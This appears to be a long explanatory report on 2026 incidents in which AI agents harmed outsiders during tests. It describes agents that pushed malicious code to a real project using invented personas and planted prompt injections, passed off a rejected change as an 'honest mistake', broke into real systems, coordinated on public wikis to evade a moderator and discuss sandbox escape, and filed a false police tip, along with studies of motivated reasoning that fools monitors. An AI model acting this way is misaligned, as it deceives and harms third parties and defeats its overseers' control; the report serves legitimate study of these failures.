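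Models differed widely in how often they took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

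That agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means. When it failed, it looked for software that the simulated network might be using, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It chose a real project whose developer had nothing to do with the test. The agent submitted harmful code to the project, researched the maintainers and invented several people who urged one of them to accept the change. It also wrote to people directly and planted prompt injections for any AI coding assistant that might read them. AISI separately recorded one agent leaving public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left.

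Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. However, AISI acknowledges that its own choices made the behaviour possible:

- It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Until then, it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.
- It had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, in order to measure the models' full ability.
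- Some task instructions contained a mistake that put the intended solution off limits. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, XenoSpectrum reports, the agent tried to attack the forbidden part of the network. But some agents also acted outside their task when the instructions were correct.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it observed only a few events under unusual conditions and could not say how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. It was also uncertain when the agent, in its reasoning, treated the people as real and when it treated them as part of the exercise. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open, so the agent did not escape its sandbox.

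AISI also stresses that the public cannot use these models in the configuration it tested. This is somewhat less reassuring for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation for defensive security work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that those customers receive it without the classifiers that protect the related, widely available Fable 5, so some organisations outside government may be running Mythos 5 in conditions fairly close to AISI's.

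### How the attempt failed

Two people appear to have kept the harmful code out. A member of the public suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. A maintainer then refused to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent then passed the problem off as an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to put the harmful code back. It continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

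The agent's activity began on July 25, but AISI's own monitoring did not catch it until the morning of July 28, when a general security system detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring evaluations in progress. The alert also depended on how the agent happened to connect to the internet, so a less conspicuous route might have delayed discovery. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

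AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what they had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also began searching past tests for similar behaviour and, according to iTnews, had scanned about 40,000 records by early August. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access.

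### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic published their follow-up studies on October 23. AISI (2026) presented its results in a post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and the details in a longer paper. The researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had targeted a real person because it had mistaken them for part of the exercise.

When an agent's record of a long task grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They removed misleading words, such as "persona" for the maintainer, and then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test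 and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the outside world. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether continuing would hurt a real person and whether it was allowed.

When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the task once it had about four clarifications. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparation as well as attempted and completed attacks. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the model could draw the right conclusion from the same information when asked.

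The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning, and with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. But the prohibition cut the number of attacks from 25 to three, whereas evidence that a real person would suffer had no measurable effect. AISI had not given the original agents such a prohibition.

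Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

All these replays start after the agent has already spent a long time preparing, so they test whether a model will abandon an attack and reveal less about why it starts one. XenoSpectrum reports that models that recognised the harm early attacked less, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

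### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of argument for this claim that they judged plainly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90 percent of the model's answers on the question, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The model took this as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI character, although many human programmers have such a file. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the route it had taken had to be the intended one. In 12 percent of answers, the model cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial.

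The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. They point out that every invalid argument they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. But the maintainer was real, and weak arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook, so this is limited evidence. The comparison between models is better evidence. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, even when they relied on a false but useful belief to do so, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

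Such reasoning could also mislead the automated monitors that developers use to read it, because a monitor may accept an agent's claim that everyone involved is simulated. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a comparable incident in its tests for this reason. Monitors would also often have little reasoning about harm to read, since only 11 to 57 percent of the replays that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit thought about harming real people or systems.

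### Did newer models improve?

To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on them. Each challenge began with an account of failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to look for other routes. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

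| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
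| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These figures compare models under pressure and do not predict how often an agent would attack someone in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 never delivered harmful code, mainly because it ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 4.8 may also look better than it should, since it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

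Anthropic and AISI agree that Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but differ on the cause. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better alignment training may be part of the reason. AISI says the newer models may have been careful only because they could tell they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in just 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, and the experiment cannot separate them. AISI's caution is justified on the evidence so far, because operators need to know how an agent behaves when it does not suspect a test.

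The rate for OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. But in 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were made up, and it might act differently if it took the setting to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues still count its attacks as important evidence, because the attacks broke the instructions even within the simulation. Models also sometimes treat real work as simulated. OpenAI found statements of this kind in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, which could still amount to many cases.

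Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called inventing identities to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs in which agents had gone beyond their task. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the agent repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer. AISI had written in August that no agent attacked its systems, which can be true only if this computer was the one AISI had given the agent to work on. Because Anthropic was assessing its own product and AISI its own mistake, AISI is sharing the records with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for review.

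### Two kinds of pressure on a volunteer

MJ Rathbun did not hide that it was an AI. It attacked a maintainer's reputation after he had made his decision, which could make him or others more reluctant to refuse the next agent. The agent in AISI's test pretended to be several people and tried to influence a decision that was still open. A maintainer who sees a few apparently unconnected users asking for the same change may reasonably conclude that the community needs it. The people behind the XZ backdoor exploited the same inference, but they had to maintain their fake personas by hand for years, while the agent in AISI's test did something similar within days.

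Personal attacks have become easier in much the same way. Writing a convincing one used to take hours of research into the target's history, so most people could expect that nobody would bother. Shambaugh argues that one person with a hundred agents could now do this to thousands. No such campaign followed in the weeks he describes, but his own case shows that an agent can find the material, write a persuasive article and publish it. A news site then added false quotations of its own.

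Professional supervision affected the agents' conduct less than one might expect, but the responses afterwards differed considerably. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent a broad goal, did not approve individual actions and could have switched it off at any time. AISI's staff set a much narrower goal and could also have stopped their agent, but they did not know what it was doing until the fourth day. AISI then ended its tests, published what had happened and contacted the people affected. Shambaugh received an anonymous explanation, and no one he could name has been held accountable for the article.

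In both cases the harmful or unwanted code stayed out because somebody looked at it and rejected it, but this protection weakens as the number of attempts grows. If reviewers caught 99 percent of harmful submissions and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried a hundred projects would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Matplotlib's rule that a person must be involved reduces maintainers' work, since they can close an agent's request without studying the code. The rule worked on MJ Rathbun, whose website disclosed that it was an AI. An agent that invents human contributors gets around the rule, and maintainers then have to examine its code as carefully as anyone else's.

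## Test agents that used public wikis, government sites and a police tip form

In 2026, agents acted on websites whose owners did not know that a test was under way. OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages for one another on an old German wiki. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did things on government sites that their developers had not intended, and an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. These agents were being trained, tested or used inside the companies that developed them, so each developer was also the operator, and it alone held the full records of what its agents had done.

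### A message board on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. It is about 25 years old, and by the spring of 2026 hardly anyone still used it. On September 4, 2026, the independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes how AI agents filled the wiki with messages that spring. The agents were apparently working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they left answers to help each other finish in time.

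Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on a different wiki on May 11 and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on May 24. A moderator noticed on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. Three days in, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. One agent posted a notice telling the others where to look if a page vanished. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on another topic at the start of July.

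According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents shared answers and also exchanged ideas for escaping OpenAI's restricted environment, attacking the wiki and posing as its moderators. Discussing an attack is less serious than carrying one out, and the four researchers acknowledge that they don't fully know what the agents did.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught them to use it. Developers train agents partly by strengthening whatever behaviour leads to success. If a few early agents happened to use the wiki and completed more tasks, later ones could have started out inclined to look there. OpenAI could test this against its training records but has not said whether it is right.

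In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, expects more capable agents to find more ways of communicating with each other, and worries that this could help them develop goals their developers did not intend. The wiki is good evidence for the expectation about communication. A comment reposted by eChai, a network for start-up founders, points out that the tasks were ordinary browsing and searching and probably did not require cooperation. But the messages the researchers describe were about finishing the test and avoiding interference with it, so they are weak evidence that the agents had acquired new goals.

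### What the published counts measure

Press reports give several figures for the size of the episode. The largest is the four researchers' count of about 18,000 messages from agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* repeats Reuters' figure of more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports nearly 17,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, which is consistent with Reuters' figure and suggests that the other thousand or so messages were on other sites. However, ICTbusiness also describes all 18,000 as posts on DseWiki.

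The agents signed their messages with 3,700 different names, an average of about five messages per name. The number of agents that took part is harder to determine, because an agent can pick a new name each time it starts and two agents can pick the same one.

### How outsiders traced the agents

The four researchers began looking because OpenAI had disclosed in July that agents in an internal evaluation had broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those agents had also used an OpenAI file-sharing service as a message board. The researchers wondered whether other agents had left traces on the open web. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted internet access might still be able to write to. Its list included forums and early wikis, and a search of such sites led them to DseWiki.

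Several clues pointed to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI shares with many other customers. The timing is stronger evidence. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the edits stopped abruptly after people or organisations connected with known OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. The researchers infer that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down.

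TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the agents belonged to the company, and noted that OpenAI had not had a chance to review the findings before publication. OpenAI later acknowledged the "wiki incident" on X and called it an instance of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions.

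Volunteers then searched for more sites, but attribution for these is much weaker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports likely agent activity on 14 or more sites, but much of it is unconfirmed and researchers have not tied most of it to any company. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving Iowa cancer statistics. In these messages, as in those on DseWiki, agents left each other help with tasks, which makes a common source plausible but does not prove it.

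The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published the results of its own investigation on October 5. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation says only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. The foundation found unapproved edits, none of them on pages that general readers see. Greig (2026) explains in *Wikimedia Foundation* that Wikipedia allows bots, but their operators must disclose them and get approval from the community's editors. Some of the edits tried to misuse a citation tool. Agents also tried and failed to exploit Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. Others used it to take notes on their tasks, apparently without coordinating. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It also reported heavy automated traffic that "may have contributed"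 to a partial outage of one service in May.

### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity on DseWiki. If its staff did stop the agents on June 22, someone at the company knew more than ten weeks before the public did, though that person may have noticed only a test going wrong, not a problem on someone else's website. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told Reuters that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison points out that this leaves open whether anyone else did.

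Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. But the DseWiki messages had been public since May, and no outsider had identified their source until the researchers went looking in late August, so a company could reasonably have expected that no one ever would.

Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadlines in EU law. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised its own framework.

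### Government websites

Agents doing research will visit government websites, which hold a lot of public data. Reading that data is usually harmless and is what the sites are for. In September, OpenAI and the research lab Transluce reported that agents had read public data on US government sites. They also reported a failed attempt on an Education Department site, which is more worrying.

Agents can cause trouble even when they are only reading pages. Vanderbilt University publishes statistics on visits to its website, and Fortune reports that agents requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. Through these requests, the agents wrote their queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key into a log that anyone could see. An outside researcher linked this activity to the agents on the wiki, but that is weaker evidence than an admission by the company that ran them.

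Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's own models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's assessment of the harm.

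Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that in one of these cases Claude submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before the last step. The public knows much more about another form, because the police department that received it spoke to the press.

### The invented murder tip

On July 18, Anthropic was running an automated test of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The model opened randomly selected webpages, thought of something a visitor might do on each one and did it. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information. The page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips.

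Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms in general. The model filled in the form as a witness might, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It also asked the police to get in touch.

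The police department's spam filter caught the tip, and no one passed it on for investigation. Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published its report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They put it at two months, but it was 81 days. They also said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

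The model sent the police a false tip without being asked to lie, and nobody reviewed the form before it went out. Whether the tip broke Anthropic's rules depends on the meaning of "destructive", which the instructions left the model to interpret. A person would probably see that a made-up sighting could send detectives to the wrong place or cast suspicion on someone innocent. The model may have treated the police form like any other form. In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

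### What it costs the owners of the sites

The most direct harm was the loss of staff time, much of it unpaid. According to the comment on eChai, agents created about 400 pages a day on DseWiki for five days, while the moderator deleted about 100 a day. On those figures, about 1,500 pages were left, and the moderator spent the evenings of the next five weeks removing them. The comment is second-hand, but its figures are plausible given the number of edits. Wikimedia has paid engineers and an approval process for bots, yet it also complained that agents drain platforms with limited resources.

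False or meaningless entries also make an institution's records less useful. Vanderbilt's visitor statistics would mislead anyone who took them as a measure of what people read. The damage could be much worse for a tip line, which works only if most people who write in have seen something. Police expect some hoaxes, but an agent can invent sightings for one site after another, and every plausible tip takes up a detective's time. The Philadelphia tip was vague and easy to discard, but a more capable model could have written a more convincing one.

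Site owners also depend on developers to find out what happened. Philadelphia police learned that an AI had written the tip only because Anthropic told them.

Developers can miss incidents too. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models read, thought and did. Anthropic later explained in its September assessment that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, the evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. On September 9, Anthropic reported that it had found nothing else as serious.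 That may well have been accurate, since a false tip is less serious than a break-in, but the police heard nothing about the tip for another four weeks.

Outside investigators can check a developer's account only if the developer gives them access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Nolan reports that the review covered roughly one week of activity and that the investigators spent only a few days in OpenAI's offices. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups have to weigh how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access. Anthropic gave METR broader terms for reviewing its own four incidents. METR has an initial eight weeks, which can be extended only if Anthropic agrees. It also gets transcripts from outside the period in question, and Anthropic's staff may share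 confidential information with it.

### Rogue agents or careless testing

News reports often call these agents "rogue", which suggests that an agent has turned against the people who run it. Others blame the developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's incidents to an error in the test environment and says that no model decided to break out. Willison uses "rogue" in his title, but he calls the wiki episode an accidental cyberattack and concludes that OpenAI's restrictions relied on a naive assumption about how websites work.

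The case for developer negligence is strong. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They also failed to specify which systems it was allowed to attack. As in AISI's tests, the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic itself believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

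In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. By September it had changed its mind and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements about what it believed. It now also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, close to what AISI's researchers later called motivated reasoning. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

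| Model | What it did | How it regarded the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 systems installed it | Kept stating that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised it was not and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, copying user data and deleting records | Knew that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched |
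| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The evidence against Mythos 5 comes mainly from experiments. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the information it was given. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 admitted more readily that someone might get hurt, but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the original could evidently have done so too. When AISI later replayed the attack on the software maintainer, it found a similar gap between what Mythos 5 said and what the model did.

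The other models are harder to judge. The internal research model stopped as soon as it understood where it was, but it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of the harm it caused, which supports the charge of negligence.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. This is some evidence against AISI researchers' suspicion that Mythos 5 learned such reasoning by being rewarded for finishing tasks. More training aimed at good conduct reduced the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about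 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

The word "rogue" fits OpenAI's wiki agents better than the Claude models in one respect. Anthropic stresses that each Claude model worked alone and never tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI's agents cooperated, advised each other on avoiding human monitors and worked around a moderator who was trying to remove them. They kept going after a person had clearly objected, which a badly designed restriction cannot explain. But they were still trying to do well on OpenAI's test, and neither company's account describes an agent pursuing a goal unrelated to its task.

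Careless testing and bad behaviour by the models are therefore compatible explanations. The developers' mistakes gave agents access to other people's websites, and the models' faults help explain what some of them did there. Better information barely changed Mythos 5's conduct, so much of the fault in that case lies in the model. The Philadelphia tip owes more to the test's design, since Anthropic sent a small model to random live pages with permission to submit forms, although the model also made up a sighting that no instruction had asked for.

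## AI agents that buy, sell and run a shop

The agents in those tests used websites whose owners had not expected them. Shops and payment companies are now preparing for agents as customers. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) gives the example of someone telling an assistant to find the best deal on the new iPhone Duo and buy it. The buyer has chosen the phone, but the agent still has to choose the seller, price, delivery date and return terms, and it may spend the money before the buyer has seen any of them.

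### One purchase, step by step

A shopping agent searches for sellers, decides which ones to consider, and asks them about stock and price. A seller may have its own agent answer and make an offer. The shopping agent can do all this without showing the buyer the shortlist or the final offer, though the buyer can ask to see either. Payment is harder to automate because, according to AP2's documentation, payment systems rely on a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent places the order, the shop and the bank cannot easily tell whether the customer wanted it.

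AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 to deal with this problem. It records the buyer's consent in mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, a Checkout Mandate in the current version specifies what the buyer wants and on what conditions. A linked Payment Mandate specifies the amount, means of payment and timing.

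If the buyer is present, their last chance to approve comes just before payment. According to Eco, a payments vendor, the agent fills in both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI agent controls. The screen shows the buyer the final terms and collects a signature. The company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the signed Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this purchase. The shop then checks that the order matches the one it prepared, takes the money and issues receipts. Either side can use these records in a dispute.

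The buyer can also approve a purchase in advance. In April 2026 Google released a version with "Human Not Present" payments, in which an agent pays on instructions that the buyer authorised earlier, for example to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The buyer approves a set of conditions and never sees the final basket. If the conditions are "a new phone for under $1,500", the mandate can prove that a $1,490 phone was within the limit, but not that the agent looked for a cheaper one or that no seller had planted instructions to influence its choice. Mandates are therefore better evidence of whether a purchase was authorised than of whether it was a good one. Contract law determines whether a bad purchase binds the buyer.

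Large companies support these standards. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports more than 60 backers at the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, and Visa has connected its agent payments to ChatGPT. It is much less clear how many people let agents shop for them in late 2026, or how much those agents buy. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, cites analysts who expect trillions of dollars in agent transactions by 2030, but he also says that today's payment infrastructure offers limited support for delegating authority to software.

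### How agents choose between offers

Experiments give a better idea of how well agents shop. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The shopping agents did not know at first who offered what, so they had to search, ask questions and compare offers before paying.

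The researchers measured a customer's gain from a purchase as

*U = V × F − P*

where *P* is the price paid and *V* is the value of the order to the customer, which they set at twice its average price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose an order costs $20 on average, so that *V* is $40. A customer who pays $18 for the right order gains $22. A customer who pays $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $15, because the formula treats the meal as worthless. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses. This is a harsh rule, since most people would still eat the meal.

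The commercial models did better with ordinary keyword search than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores its other features. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The agents could evidently talk usefully with sellers, and much of their trouble was in finding the right ones.

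When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

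Sellers had a large advantage if they made the first offer. Models accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was 4.5 times (60 percent against 13.3 percent). In a related test of search order, the businesses were identical. If the offers here were also equally good, the customer lost nothing when the agent accepted the first one. But an agent that never waits will miss a better offer that comes later, which would give sellers more reason to answer quickly than to cut their prices.

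The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, ordering agents to choose them or falsely claiming that an emergency had closed their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did well, and manipulative businesses typically received less than one of three possible payments from them, though Gemini had some trouble with the fake emergency. GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business.

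Newer models have replaced all of these and may well be harder to fool. The market also had no reviews or repeat customers, so restaurants could lie about their competitors without the bad reviews and lost business that would follow in real life. The large differences between models are likely to keep mattering as models improve, because people will not all use the best one.

### Do people notice a weak agent?

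Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The employees later met to exchange the goods.

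Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and did not tell participants how the runs differed. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, so nobody actually lost money by having a weaker agent.

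| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 means fair to both sides | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The median item sold for $12, so these differences are considerable. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent represented the seller and $38 when a Haiku agent did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not reliably change its results, which suggests that people cannot make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

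People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Of 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. The group is too small to show that nobody noticed, and the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues. But they saw the results of all four runs before ranking them. An ordinary customer would see only one result, and would find it even harder to tell that another agent could have got a better price.

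### Claude as a shopkeeper

In early 2025, Anthropic had already worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the same office. The agent, called Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and posed as its wholesaler, so people still handled every order.

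Claudius lost money, mostly because it was too willing to do what customers asked. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. When one pointed out that nearly everybody who shopped there qualified for its employee discount, it promised to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On the night of March 31 it began claiming to be a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and red tie.

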